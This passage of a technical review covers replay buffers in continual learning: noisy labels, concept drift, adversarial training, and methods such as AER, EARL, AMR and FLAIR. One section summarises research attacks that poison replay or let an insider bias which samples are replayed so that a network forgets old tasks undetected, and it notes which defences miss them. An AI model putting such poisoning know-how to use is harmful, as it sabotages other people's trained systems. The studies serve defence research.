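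With reservoir sampling, the buffer has on average the same share of mislabelled examples as the stream, but far fewer correct examples to outweigh them. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong. Of the 500 training images labelled "bear", about 300 show bears and the other 200 show various other things, so bears are still by far the most common. At the end of training, a buffer of 500 holds about five images per class. The chance that at least three of the five are mislabelled is 32%, so for about a third of the classes, most of the stored examples would be wrong.

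Millunzi's doctoral thesis, *Learning under Noise and Compositionality*, argues that replay reinforces wrong labels by reusing them. *PACOL* (2023) reports that deliberately flipped labels do much more damage in continual learning than in ordinary training on all the data at once. However, its experiments used generative replay and methods that restrict weight changes, not a buffer of real images.

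### Finding wrong labels through forgetting

Networks usually learn correctly labelled images first, because these share patterns with many others. A high loss early in training therefore suggests that a label is wrong. This sign soon disappears for images in the buffer, because frequent replay lets the network memorise wrong labels too.

*May the Forgetting Be with You* (Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues, 2024) introduces Alternate Experience Replay (AER), which restores the difference in loss between mislabelled and correctly labelled images by switching replay off in every other pass over the task's data. Without replay, the loss rises quickly on mislabelled images and stays lower on correctly labelled ones. AER updates the buffer only during the passes without replay. After each of these passes, it resets the weights to their values from before the pass, so that the network doesn't keep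 the forgetting. The drawback is that only half of the passes contribute to the final network.

The theoretical support comes from a theorem about a linear classifier that first fits a dataset with some wrong labels perfectly, then trains on correctly labelled data from the same classes. After a suitable time, it has probably forgotten the wrong labels but kept the correct ones, even for rare examples. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to AER, where the later data come from new classes and also contain wrong labels. Without replay, the network can also forget correct labels, but AER only requires that it forget the wrong ones faster.

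A second procedure, Asymmetric Balanced Sampling (ABS), decides which images enter and leave the buffer. It discards the 75% of each new batch with the highest loss and treats the rest as candidates for storage. To make room, it first chooses between images from the current task and older ones, in proportion to their numbers in the buffer. If 100 of 500 stored images come from the current task, one of those leaves with probability 20%. Within the current task, ABS prefers to remove images with a high loss, which may be mislabelled. Among older images it prefers to remove those with a low loss. By then most wrong labels should be gone, and a high loss more often marks an unusual but correct example. (As printed, the formula divides the negative scores of old images by their negative sum, which cancels the minus sign, so the code presumably reverses the order in some other way.)

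Keeping unusual examples matters because a buffer of only easy images would represent even less of each class's variation, which would make memory overfitting worse.

Millunzi and colleagues tested the two procedures on CIFAR-100, on recordings of human movements, and on food photographs from the web. Accuracy was on average 4.71 points higher than with existing methods that use the loss to clean the buffer.

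### Results for different kinds of wrong labels

EARL extends this work to more sources of error, pretrained networks and text. These are final accuracies on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images and randomly changed labels, for ER-ACE with and without EARL:

| Share of wrong labels | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER-ACE | 50.1% | 45.8% | 42.4% | 31.1% | 22.2% | 11.7% |
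| ER-ACE with EARL | 49.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 44.3% | 40.4% | 26.3% |

With correct labels, EARL barely reduces accuracy. It raises accuracy by only one point at 5% label noise, but by 18 points at 40%. At 40%, its accuracy exceeds the 38.5% of a network trained on all tasks together with the same noisy labels. Forgetting falls from 34.6 to 21.1 points.

How much of the gain comes from a cleaner buffer? One comparison in *EARL* varied only how strictly the method filtered new images before storing them. With 40% wrong labels and no filter, 65% of the stored labels were correct and accuracy was 27.0%. When the method discarded three quarters of each batch, 98% of the stored labels were correct and accuracy was 40.4%. In both cases the network still trained on the same noisy stream, so errors in the buffer caused a large part of the damage. (The filter also changes which correctly labelled images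 the buffer holds, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

A stricter filter doesn't always help. Discarding 90% of each batch left the share of correct labels at 98% but lowered accuracy by one point, perhaps because the stored images became too similar. With 60% wrong labels, discarding 90% raised accuracy from 26.3% to 30.7%. The best setting therefore depends on the noise rate, which is usually unknown.

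Random errors are also the easiest to find. Millunzi and colleagues report much smaller gains when people, CLIP or web searches supplied the labels:

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | 500 stored images, without and with EARL | 2,000 stored images, without and with EARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, random changes | 40% | 12.6% → 27.9% | 22.2% → 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100, human annotators | 40.2% | 25.5% → 30.7% | 34.7% → 38.5% |
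| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 35.3% | 30.5% → 33.2% | 39.3% → 41.0% |
| Animal photographs from the web | 8% | 31.9% → 34.2% | 37.3% → 38.7% |

People and CLIP tend to confuse similar classes. A wolf labelled "coyote" shares many features with coyotes, so training that preserves the coyote class also helps preserve the error. This fits the results of another experiment, in which networks trained on one half of CIFAR-100 and then on the other forgot random wrong labels around the 16th pass, but CLIP's wrong labels only around the 39th. Human and CLIP errors also did less damage to begin with, so there was less to repair.

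### When an old class changes

A correct label can go out of date when the class itself changes, which is called concept drift. For example, if a network learned the class "cat" from kittens and later has to recognise adult cats, the stored kittens no longer represent the images it will receive. Replaying them preserves the old appearance, and the network can learn the new one only from new images. Under feature drift alone, the stored kittens would still be good examples, and replaying them could help.

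In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025) detect such changes when labelled images of an old class reappear. A separate pretrained network computes class probabilities $p_k$ for each stored and new image, which give its uncertainty about that image, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$. This network's weights stay frozen, so feature drift in the learner can't trigger a detection.

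Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR) then compares the two sets of uncertainties with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If four stored images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and four new ones have 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the gap is largest at 0.4. All of the stored values are at or below 0.4, compared with a quarter of the new ones, so the statistic is 0.75. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, AMR deletes all stored images of the class and fills their slots with new ones. AMR would miss a change that leaves the network's uncertainty the same.

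Ashrafee and colleagues explain the benefit with gradients. Let $G_{\text{new}}$ and $G_{\text{old}}$ be the average gradients for the new and old appearance of the class, and let $\alpha$ be the share of its stored images that are up to date. Training on the new data and the buffer together then follows

$$G = (1+\alpha)\,G_{\text{new}} + (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{old}}.$$

For example, $G_{\text{new}} = (1, 0)$ and $G_{\text{old}} = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$ partly oppose each other. If the whole buffer is outdated, $G$ is $(0.4,\ 0.8)$ and its cosine similarity to $G_{\text{new}}$ is only 0.45. The similarity rises to 0.95 when half the images are replaced and to 1 when all of them are.

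Reservoir sampling replaces outdated images slowly. Suppose a 500-image buffer holds about 83 images of each of six classes after a stream of 30,000 images. One class then returns with a new appearance. After 500 new images, the buffer holds about 82 old and 8 new images of that class. Even after 5,000, it holds about 71 old and 71 new. AMR replaces all the old images of that class after 83 new ones.

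The experiments used altered versions of Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, in which old classes returned with strong image corruption. Across five replay methods, AMR reached about the same accuracy as retraining on the full labelled set of changed images, with far fewer labels and less computation. Surprisingly, drift did more harm with 5,000 stored images than with 500. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a network with a small buffer forgets the old appearance more and so adapts to the new one more easily. A higher share of outdated images can't be the reason, because under reservoir sampling that share doesn't depend on buffer size.

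AMR treats a class's old appearance as worthless, which is right only if that appearance never comes back. A model that has learned to recognise adult cats may still need to recognise kittens, and roads look like summer roads again after winter. For such classes, the buffer should keep some images of both the old and new appearances, and tests should measure accuracy on each. Ashrafee and colleagues had to leave out data augmentation because it interferes with their detector. This is a real drawback, as augmentation raised ordinary replay's accuracy by 9 to 14 points in the experiments of Caccia and colleagues.

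### More images at lower quality

One might also degrade stored images on purpose to fit more of them into the same memory. An uncompressed CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes. Halving its width and height reduces that to 768 bytes, so four reduced images fit in the space of one original.

When Caccia and colleagues increased the buffer from 5 to 20 full-quality images per class, accuracy on split CIFAR-10 rose by 7 to 12 points, depending on the method and on augmentation. This is a rough estimate of what could be gained by shrinking the images to store more of them. Shrinking would improve accuracy overall as long as the loss of detail lowered it by less than that. Larger images may lose less accuracy when shrunk, because they often contain more detail than the network needs.

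The old classes might all appear blurred in training while the new ones appeared sharp. The network could then use sharpness to tell old classes from new ones, and misclassify sharp test images of old classes as new. Shrinking some of the new images in the same way would make this shortcut less useful. An experiment would need to keep the number of bytes fixed. It would also need to test on sharp images, because training on blurred images could improve accuracy on blurred test images even if the network forgot more about sharp ones.

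### Who can tamper with replay?

An early study of deliberate tampering is Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*. The learner in this study stores no images and trains a generator to produce samples of old tasks. *BrainWash* (2024) covers methods with a buffer as well as methods without one, and in Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, the attacker is an insider at the organisation that trains the network. The three studies assume different kinds of access:

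| Study | What the attacker controls or knows | What the attacker can't access |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Training data of the current task | The learner's weights and the replayed samples |
| *BrainWash* | Data of the newest task, and the current weights | Data of earlier tasks |
| Sharshar and colleagues | Which stored samples the network replays, with read-only access to their labels and recorded losses | The network's weights and the incoming training data |

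Openly wrong labels are easy to notice because they lower accuracy on the current task. When Kang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels on split MNIST, that accuracy fell below 20% from the second task on. Their attack instead gives the mislabelled samples a distinguishing feature, so the classifier learns their wrong labels separately from ordinary samples. In one experiment, accuracy on clean images of the first task stayed near 100% during training on that task. The generator's later copies lose the feature but keep the wrong labels, so the network forgets the task after moving on to the next, when the original data are no longer available.

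A buffer that stores exact copies would preserve the distinguishing feature, so this mechanism would fail. Heavily compressing the stored images might bring the weakness back. A standard defence that searches a trained classifier for hidden triggers detected simpler versions of the attack but not the final one.

In *Amnesia*, every stored image and label stays correct. An insider changes only which samples are replayed. The number replayed stays fixed, and their mix of classes must stay close to the buffer's. These results are for the more cautious of two versions of the attack, with 500 stored images. Forgetting is the average drop from the accuracy right after each task.

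| | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, tampered | Forgetting, normal | Forgetting, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary replay | 50.4% | 29.3% | 55.1 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ER-ACE | 65.2% | 34.2% | 15.2 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary replay | 35.2% | 20.3% | 57.4 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ER-ACE | 44.2% | 23.3% | 21.3 | 65.6 |
| TinyImageNet, ordinary replay | 17.0% | 8.2% | 21.3 | 39.3 |
| TinyImageNet, ER-ACE | 23.5% | 13.1% | 15.7 | 45.1 |

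With ER-ACE on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the four old tasks fell by an average of 41.7 points more than usual. Averaged over all five tasks, that is 33.4 points, enough to explain the whole 31-point drop in final accuracy. The network therefore learned new tasks about as well as before, so checking accuracy on only the current task would not reveal the problem.

The size of the effect is hard to explain, though. In this experiment, 95% of the replay batches used at most 1% of the permitted deviation from the normal class mix, although the method as described should use nearly all of it. In a balanced batch of 50 images from ten classes, swapping one image for one of another class would use about 4% of the permitted deviation, so the class mix must have been almost normal in nearly every batch. The choice of images within each class could still matter, but a control that only favoured high-loss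 images raised accuracy from 65.2% to 68.6%. An independent replication would be valuable before anyone relies on these figures.

Sharshar and colleagues tested only defences that monitor the class mix, in single batches and over ten batches at a time. The cautious version of the attack stayed within their threshold for the ten-batch check in every combination of dataset and replay method, while the more aggressive version exceeded it in several. They also proposed verifying sample selection, protecting its logs against changes and monitoring more than class counts, but did not test these ideas. A monitor could, for example, count how often each stored image is replayed. Under random replay, these counts should be roughly equal for images that have been in the buffer equally long, so a preference for particular images would show up even if the class mix looked normal.

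## What does adversarial training on every task do to forgetting?

Adversarial training also puts altered images into the training batches, but the trainer alters them on purpose and keeps the correct labels. It reliably makes a network more robust when all the data are available at once. A continual learner benefits only if the robustness it gains on one task lasts through later tasks, and if the altered images don't make it forget what it has already learned.

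Mi and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on split CIFAR-10. They perturbed the new images and the stored ones alike, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. These are their class-incremental results, averaged over three runs:

| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Forgetting, clean | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Forgetting, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 stored images, ordinary | 48.80% | 60.00 | 0.27% | 12.60 |
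| 200 stored images, adversarial | 28.18% | 80.58 | 17.86% | 69.58 |
| 5,120 stored images, ordinary | 83.34% | 15.35 | 0.08% | 13.65 |
| 5,120 stored images, adversarial | 61.88% | 37.72 | 27.28% | 41.66 |
| All data at once, ordinary | 91.81% | – | 0.00% | – |
| All data at once, adversarial | 79.33% | – | 50.93% | – |

With 200 stored images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 21 points and raised forgetting by as much. In return, the network reached 17.86% under PGD-20, barely more than the 15.65% that adversarial training reached without any replay. A network that withstood attacks only on the last task's two classes could score at most 20%, so nearly all of this robustness was probably for ships and trucks. (Robust forgetting is much higher after adversarial training mainly because an ordinary network has little robustness to lose.)

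With a buffer of 5,120 images, a tenth of the training set, the adversarially trained network reached 78% of the clean accuracy of joint adversarial training but only 54% of its robust accuracy. Robustness therefore seems to need more old data than clean accuracy does. Limited network capacity probably doesn't explain the shortfall, because joint training did much better on the same classes.

The other replay methods in the study showed the same pattern. With 200 stored images, forgetting rose by 27 points for Dark Experience Replay, by 15 for DER++, and by 13 for X-DER, a later extension that also keeps new images from lowering the scores of old classes. Their final accuracy under PGD-20 was between 14% and 17%.

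### Separating forgetting from poor learning

Average accuracy $A_T$ and forgetting $F_T$ together show how much of a low forgetting score is due to poor learning. Let $B_T$ be the average of each task's best accuracy, with the last task counted at its final accuracy. From the definitions,

$$B_T = A_T + \frac{T-1}{T}\,F_T,$$

which for five tasks is $A_T + 0.8\,F_T$. With 200 stored images, $B_T$ is 48.80 + 0.8 × 60.00 = 96.8% for ordinary replay and 28.18 + 0.8 × 80.58 = 92.6% for adversarial training. Adversarial training thus made the tasks slightly harder to learn, which cost about 4 points of final accuracy. The other 16 or so went to higher forgetting.

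Without replay, adversarial training instead reduced forgetting, from 96.39 to 91.93 points, but final accuracy also fell slightly, from 19.66% to 19.34%. Forgetting fell only because the network had learned less to begin with.

Even the 16 points are not all lost knowledge. Part of the drop comes from the growing number of classes, and this part is larger after adversarial training. In jointly trained networks, accuracy after ordinary training was 98.17% when the network was given the task and 91.81% when it had to choose among all ten classes, a gap of 6 points. After adversarial training, the figures were 94.80% and 79.33%, a gap of 15 points. A network that forgot nothing would therefore probably show about 9 more points of apparent forgetting after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

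The task-incremental setting avoids this problem. Adversarial training still doubled forgetting there, from 5.00 to 10.23 points with 200 stored images, while clean accuracy fell from 92.89% to 84.49%. So adversarial training increases forgetting, but the class-incremental figures exaggerate the effect.

In the task-incremental setting, accuracy was 44.30% under PGD-20 and 44.69% under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. AutoAttack may have stopped at errors that disappear once the network is given the task identity.

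### Why perturbed images push harder on old classes

For a new image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to an old class's logit is $p_{\text{old}}$, the probability that the network gives to that class, so training lowers the logit in proportion to $p_{\text{old}}$. An attack on the image raises wrong logits and lowers the correct one. This increases $p_{\text{old}}$, so training lowers the old class's logit more.

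Suppose a clean new image has a logit of 1 for an old class and 2 for its own class, and the attack swaps the two values. Then

$$p_{\text{old}}^{\text{clean}} = \frac{e^1}{e^1+e^2} = 0.27, \qquad p_{\text{old}}^{\text{attacked}} = \frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1} = 0.73.$$

The perturbed image pushes the old class down 2.7 times as hard. This adds to the abrupt drift at task boundaries, where new images already push old classes' vectors away from those classes' samples.

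By the same arithmetic, attacking a stored old image helps the old class. If the image's logits are 2 for its own class and 1 for a new class, the attack again swaps them, and the gradient on the old logit goes from −0.27 to −0.73, so training raises that logit 2.7 times as strongly. Perturbing only the stored images should therefore reduce forgetting, because the clean new images still push the old logits down with a gradient of 0.27. Mi and colleagues present this part of the argument as speculation in their preprint.

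When both kinds of image are perturbed, the push and the pull both grow. Mi and colleagues argue that the push is stronger because there are so few stored images. But a small buffer doesn't by itself give the old images less weight, as replay can fill half of every batch with them. A likelier reason is memory overfitting, which eventually lets the network classify even perturbed versions of the stored images with confidence. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the pull is only 0.05. The new images are far more varied, and the network keeps making errors on them.

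The derivation also assumes that the attack moves a new image towards the old classes. But an attack only has to raise the loss, and the easiest way to do that with an image of a ship may be to make it look like a truck, which belongs to the same task. The probabilities of the old classes could then fall. The assumption is most plausible just after a task switch, when the network still confuses new images with old classes. Mi and colleagues found that perturbed images produced larger gradients at the head than clean ones throughout training, but this would be true whichever class the attack moved them towards.

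ER-ACE is a better check because it removes the old classes from the loss on new images, which reduces the push toward zero. Cho and colleagues combined it with adversarial training on all images, using 2,000 stored images. Their third dataset, SVHN, contains photographs of house numbers.

| | Clean accuracy, ordinary replay | Clean accuracy, ER-ACE | PGD-20, ordinary replay | PGD-20, ER-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
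| CIFAR-10 | 52.03% | 62.93% | 24.23% | 20.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.09% | 31.87% | 7.00% | 7.00% |
| SVHN | 57.76% | 78.36% | 21.00% | 27.26% |

Clean accuracy rose by 11 to 21 points with ER-ACE, so the push on old classes does considerable damage. Part of this gain is unrelated to the perturbations, since ER-ACE also helps in ordinary training. Robust accuracy improved only on SVHN. It fell on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the loss no longer penalises the network for mistaking a perturbed ship for an airplane.

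### Calibrating the logits

The remedy that Mi and colleagues propose weakens the push without removing it. During training, they subtract a value $v_i$ from the logit $h_i$ of each class before computing the loss:

$$h_i^{\text{cal}} = h_i - v_i, \qquad v_i = -\log\frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j} - \alpha_i.$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of available images of class $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a setting that adjusts the strength. Old classes get a larger $v_i$ than current ones. At test time, the network uses its logits unchanged.

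Suppose the calibration in the example subtracts 2 from the old class's logit and nothing from the new one's. The perturbed new image's logits change from 2 and 1 to 0 and 1. The old class's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27, so the push on the old logit is no stronger than it is for the clean image without calibration. The perturbed stored image's logits change from 1 and 2 to −1 and 2. The probability of its correct class, the old one, falls from 0.27 to 0.05, so the pull on the old logit rises from 0.73 to 0.95. The subtraction therefore protects the old class in both halves of the batch.

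Class sizes alone can make the calibration large. At the start of the second task on CIFAR-10, a 200-image buffer holds about 100 images of each old class, compared with 5,000 of each new class. The first part of the formula then subtracts $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ more from the old logits than from the new ones. To still classify the stored images correctly, the network has to keep its raw logits for old classes high, which counteracts its bias towards new classes at test time.

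The head in these experiments has outputs for all ten classes from the start. Subtracting values only from the logits of old and current classes would raise the predicted probabilities of future classes, so training would push their logits down before the network had seen any examples of them. To prevent this, Mi and colleagues give future classes the average calibration of the classes seen so far.

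### Choosing which images to store

A small buffer also makes the perturbations less useful. At the end of split CIFAR-10, a 200-slot buffer holds about 20 airplanes. The network may distinguish these 20 from ships by a detail they happen to share, such as the shape of the tail. The attack will then alter that detail, and the network will learn to classify the images correctly despite the change. Airplanes without the detail may still be vulnerable to other perturbations that were not used in training.

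To measure this bias, Mi and colleagues compared the gradient directions of a continual learner with those of a jointly trained network, with both trained adversarially. The directions differed considerably, but less with 5,120 stored images than with 200.

They call the problem gradient obfuscation, a term that usually describes networks whose gradients are so uninformative that PGD fails and robustness looks better than it is. That doesn't seem to be happening here, because AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, lowered robust accuracy only from 17.86% to 16.94%. The learner's gradients can still be used to find its weaknesses, but they poorly indicate which perturbations the whole class needs to withstand.

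The proposed solution is to select images for the buffer more carefully. Adversarial training already runs ten PGD steps on each image, and the method counts how many of those steps lead to a wrong answer. An image that the network misclassifies from the fifth step onwards has a count of 6. The method chooses buffer images at random from those with a count below 5. The idea is that easily attacked images lie close to the current decision boundary and represent their class poorly.

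The count needs no extra passes through the network. According to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, one pass over the data takes 356 seconds with ordinary adversarial replay and 358 seconds with both remedies.

### How much do the two remedies help?

Mi and colleagues also tested the remedies with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that trains on the correct labels of clean images and penalizes differences between the network's outputs for each clean image and its perturbed copy. The column for average best accuracy uses the formula for $B_T$.

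| Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental | Clean accuracy | Forgetting, clean | Average best accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 images, adversarial training | 28.18% | 80.58 | 92.6% | 17.86% |
| with both remedies | 35.68% | 71.18 | 92.6% | 18.40% |
| 200 images, TRADES | 22.42% | 77.25 | 84.2% | 15.72% |
| with both remedies | 43.34% | 33.40 | 70.1% | 19.85% |
| 5,120 images, adversarial training | 61.88% | 37.72 | 92.1% | 27.28% |
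| with both remedies | 64.34% | 23.64 | 83.3% | 31.31% |

With adversarial training and 200 images, the network learned its tasks as well as before, so the whole 7.5-point gain came from reduced forgetting. In the other two comparisons, the network also learned its tasks less well. With TRADES, forgetting fell by 44 points, but average best accuracy fell by 14 points.

Clean accuracy was always lower than with ordinary replay, which reached 48.80% with 200 images and 83.34% with 5,120. The gains in robust accuracy were small, and the best result was almost 20 points below joint adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, the remedies raised clean accuracy from 18.77% to 31.93% and accuracy under PGD-20 from 7.20% to 9.61%.

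Adding the components to TRADES one at a time shows how misleading a forgetting score can be:

| TRADES, 200 stored images | Clean accuracy | Forgetting, clean | Average best accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 22.42% | 77.25 | 84.2% | 15.72% |
| Calibration of old and current classes | 37.88% | 21.76 | 55.3% | 18.58% |
| and selection of stored images | 37.45% | 10.29 | 45.7% | 19.81% |
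| and calibration of future classes | 43.34% | 33.40 | 70.1% | 19.85% |

The version with the least forgetting also learned its tasks worst, with an average best accuracy of only 46%. Calibrating the future classes tripled forgetting but raised final accuracy by 6 points, because the network learned new tasks properly again. Forgetting varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of about 11 points for the last two rows.

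Most of the benefit came from calibration. Under PGD-20, selection without calibration barely changed class-incremental accuracy, from 15.72% to 15.50%, but raised task-incremental accuracy from 51.33% to 59.50%. Excluding only the images that fooled the network at all ten steps worked just as well, at 59.88%. The strictest rule, which admitted only images that never fooled the network, gave 56.92%, perhaps because the stored images were then too similar.

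In one experiment, Mi and colleagues replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer. With both remedies, its clean accuracy rose from 29.22% to 40.41% and its accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 18.05% to 30.42%. The gain in robustness was much larger than for the ResNet. They don't state whether the transformer was pretrained. This could make a large difference, because pretrained networks lose much less of the information in their features.

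The *Supplementary Materials* also give two different clean accuracies for adversarial training with both remedies and 200 stored images, 35.68% in one table and 47.70% in another. The lower value matches the main paper.

### Keeping the loss flat

An adversarially trained network normally has a flat loss around its training images, meaning that small changes to an image barely change the loss. Cho and colleagues argue that continual learners lose this flatness on old tasks when they learn new ones. They measure the change with gradient forgetting (GF) and Hessian forgetting (HF):

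$$\text{GF} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\lVert\nabla f_T(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\rVert_2, \qquad \text{HF} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i}\lVert H_T(x)-H_i(x)\rVert_F.$$

Here $D_i$ is the test data of task $i$ and $f_i$ is the network after learning that task. The gradient $\nabla f$ gives the slope of the output with respect to the image, and the Hessian $H$ gives its curvature. A value of zero would mean that the network's response around old images had not changed.

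Their method, FLAIR, is designed to keep both measures low. It also removes a conflict between adversarial training and distillation, which trains the current network to reproduce the outputs of its previous version. For the perturbed new image with logits of 2 for the old class and 1 for the new one, cross-entropy pushes the old logit down, while distillation pulls it toward the previous network's output.

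FLAIR separates the logits to avoid this. The label loss treats each class of the current task as a separate yes-or-no question and ignores the outputs for old classes. Only distillation acts on those. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the perturbed image, $\ell$ the binary cross-entropy, and the superscripts "new" and "old" the two groups of outputs. The loss is

$$\ell\big(f_t^{\text{new}}(\tilde{x}),\,y\big) + \alpha\,\ell\big(f_t^{\text{old}}(\tilde{x}),\,f_{t-1}(\tilde{x})\big) + \beta\,D\big(\Delta f_t,\,\Delta f_{t-1}\big),$$

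where $\Delta f = f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$ is the change in output that the perturbation causes, and $D$ measures how much that change differs between the current and previous networks.

The last term is there to preserve flatness. Calculating Hessians during training would be expensive, but a Taylor expansion shows that the change in output already contains information about slope and curvature. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

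$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(x)^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta.$$

Suppose the image has a single pixel and both networks give it a score of 1. The previous network has a slope of 2 and no curvature, while the current one has a slope of 6 and a curvature of −10. If the attack lowers the pixel by 0.1, the previous network's score changes by −0.2 and the current one's by −0.6 − 0.05 = −0.65. Distillation on the clean image would miss this difference, but the flatness term captures it.

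Preserving this difference does not ensure that the gradient and Hessian are preserved, although Cho and colleagues write that it does. A network with a slope of 1 and a curvature of −20 would change its score by −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2, the same as the previous network. Each perturbation tests the response in only one direction, and many combinations of slope and curvature can produce the same change. Training uses many images and perturbations, which makes such coincidences less likely.

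On split CIFAR-10, Hessian forgetting was 2.184 for ordinary adversarial training, 1.139 for FLAIR without the flatness term, and 0.665 for the full method. Gradient forgetting followed the same order, and was 0.964 for FLAIR without the flatness term. Separated logits and distillation therefore account for much of the reduction. The large values for ordinary adversarial training may partly reflect forgetting of the tasks themselves, because a network that no longer recognises an old task will also respond differently to perturbations of that task's images.

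Ru and colleagues pursue the same goal with double gradient projection, which forbids changes in the network's response to perturbations. FLAIR only penalises these changes, so some can still occur when they help the network learn a new task. FLAIR also uses a single output layer for all tasks, whereas Ru and colleagues gave each task its own on CIFAR-100.

### What FLAIR gains

Cho and colleagues compared FLAIR with adversarially trained versions of earlier methods. They measure robust forgetting from the accuracy right after each task instead of the best accuracy. Adding four fifths of it to the final accuracy under PGD-20 therefore gives the average robust accuracy that the network had when it first learned each task. These are the results on split CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images:

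| | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PGD-20 | Forgetting, PGD-20 | PGD-20 when first learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.73% | 23.86% | 24.34% | 59.35 | 71.8% |
| iCaRL | 57.78% | 25.87% | 27.29% | 13.51 | 38.1% |
| UCIR | 62.90% | 26.12% | 29.23% | 30.71 | 53.8% |
| FLAIR | 63.81% | 27.65% | 30.28% | 12.08 | 39.9% |
| FLAIR+ | 61.29% | 30.06% | 33.35% | 12.49 | 43.3% |

FLAIR reduced robust forgetting by 47 points compared with adversarial training alone, but its final robust accuracy was only 6 points higher because it was much less robust when it first learned each task. Its robust accuracy at that point was about 40%, compared with 72% for adversarial training alone, though it retained most of what it learned.

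The gains were larger on CIFAR-100, where FLAIR reached 17.04% under PGD-20, compared with 9.73% for iCaRL, the best earlier method on that measure. On SVHN, FLAIR reached 31.11%, compared with 25.38% for UCIR, and was 4 points ahead of ER-ACE.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 without stored images shows what each part contributes:

| FLAIR without a buffer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Forgetting, PGD-20 |
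|---|---|---|---|
| Separated logits without distillation | 22.55% | 11.07% | 53.34 |
| Separated logits with distillation | 40.24% | 16.60% | 28.41 |
| and the flatness term | 43.64% | 18.42% | 22.09 |
| and data augmentation (FLAIR+) | 44.22% | 22.42% | 24.66 |

Distillation contributed most to clean accuracy. Preserving the slope and curvature with the flatness term helped modestly, adding 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points under PGD-20. Data augmentation raised robust accuracy by another 4 points, although forgetting increased slightly.

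The effect of augmentation fits the general finding that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training, and a continual learner has little old data. (An earlier approach, which Mi and colleagues discuss, made up for this with a large collection of unlabelled photographs, but its owners have since withdrawn the collection over privacy concerns.)

Augmentation also helps the older methods, sometimes enough to nearly close the gap. With it, iCaRL reached 17.29% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-100, compared with 18.03% for FLAIR+. On CIFAR-10, UCIR with augmentation reached 29.81% under AutoAttack, almost the same as FLAIR+ at 30.06%, but its robust forgetting was 56.48 points, compared with 12.49 for FLAIR+. Probably UCIR was highly robust on recent tasks and had little robustness on old ones, while FLAIR+ was more evenly robust across tasks. Which method is better depends on whether the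 old classes still matter as much as the new ones.

The ranking also changes somewhat with the network. On MobileNetV2, a smaller architecture, UCIR without augmentation had the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, at 29.00%, ahead of FLAIR+ at 28.07% and FLAIR at 27.32%. Cho and colleagues nonetheless describe FLAIR as consistently superior on this network, and its lead was much clearer on SVHN.

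### Should the buffer favour images near the boundary?

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, propose Task-Aware Boundary Augmentation (TABA), which rests on the opposite assumption from the selection rule of Mi and colleagues. Images near a decision boundary are the easiest to attack, so TABA treats them as the most useful for robustness. It takes such images from the buffer and from the new data and mixes them in pairs:

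$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b.$$

The mixing weight $\lambda$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so each mixture contains about equal parts of both images. These mixtures should give the network more examples between old and new classes, where the buffer alone provides few.

On split CIFAR-10 with 2,000 stored images, Bai and colleagues report that TABA reaches 65.97% clean accuracy and 19.74% under AutoAttack. Adversarially trained iCaRL, on which TABA builds, reaches 60.36% and 16.71%. Cho and colleagues could not reproduce the gain. In their implementation, TABA reached 40.48% and 18.45% when mixing with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 59.94% and 24.18% with $\lambda = 0$, which switches the mixing off. Their version of iCaRL reached 57.78% and 25.87%.

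TABA's code is not public, so the new implementation may have missed an important detail. The two papers' results for iCaRL under AutoAttack differ by 9 points, more than any gain Bai and colleagues report for TABA on this test. There is therefore no strong evidence for or against using boundary images. Mi and colleagues found that excluding easily attacked images clearly helped only when the network knew the task.

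## Does perturbing only the stored samples reduce forgetting?

Perturbing only the stored images should keep the stronger pull that adversarial training gives the old classes, without the extra push from perturbed new images. It also adds variety to a small buffer, which should limit overfitting to the stored samples. Several replay methods work this way, differing mainly in the direction of the perturbation.

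### Towards the next update, a higher loss or a new image

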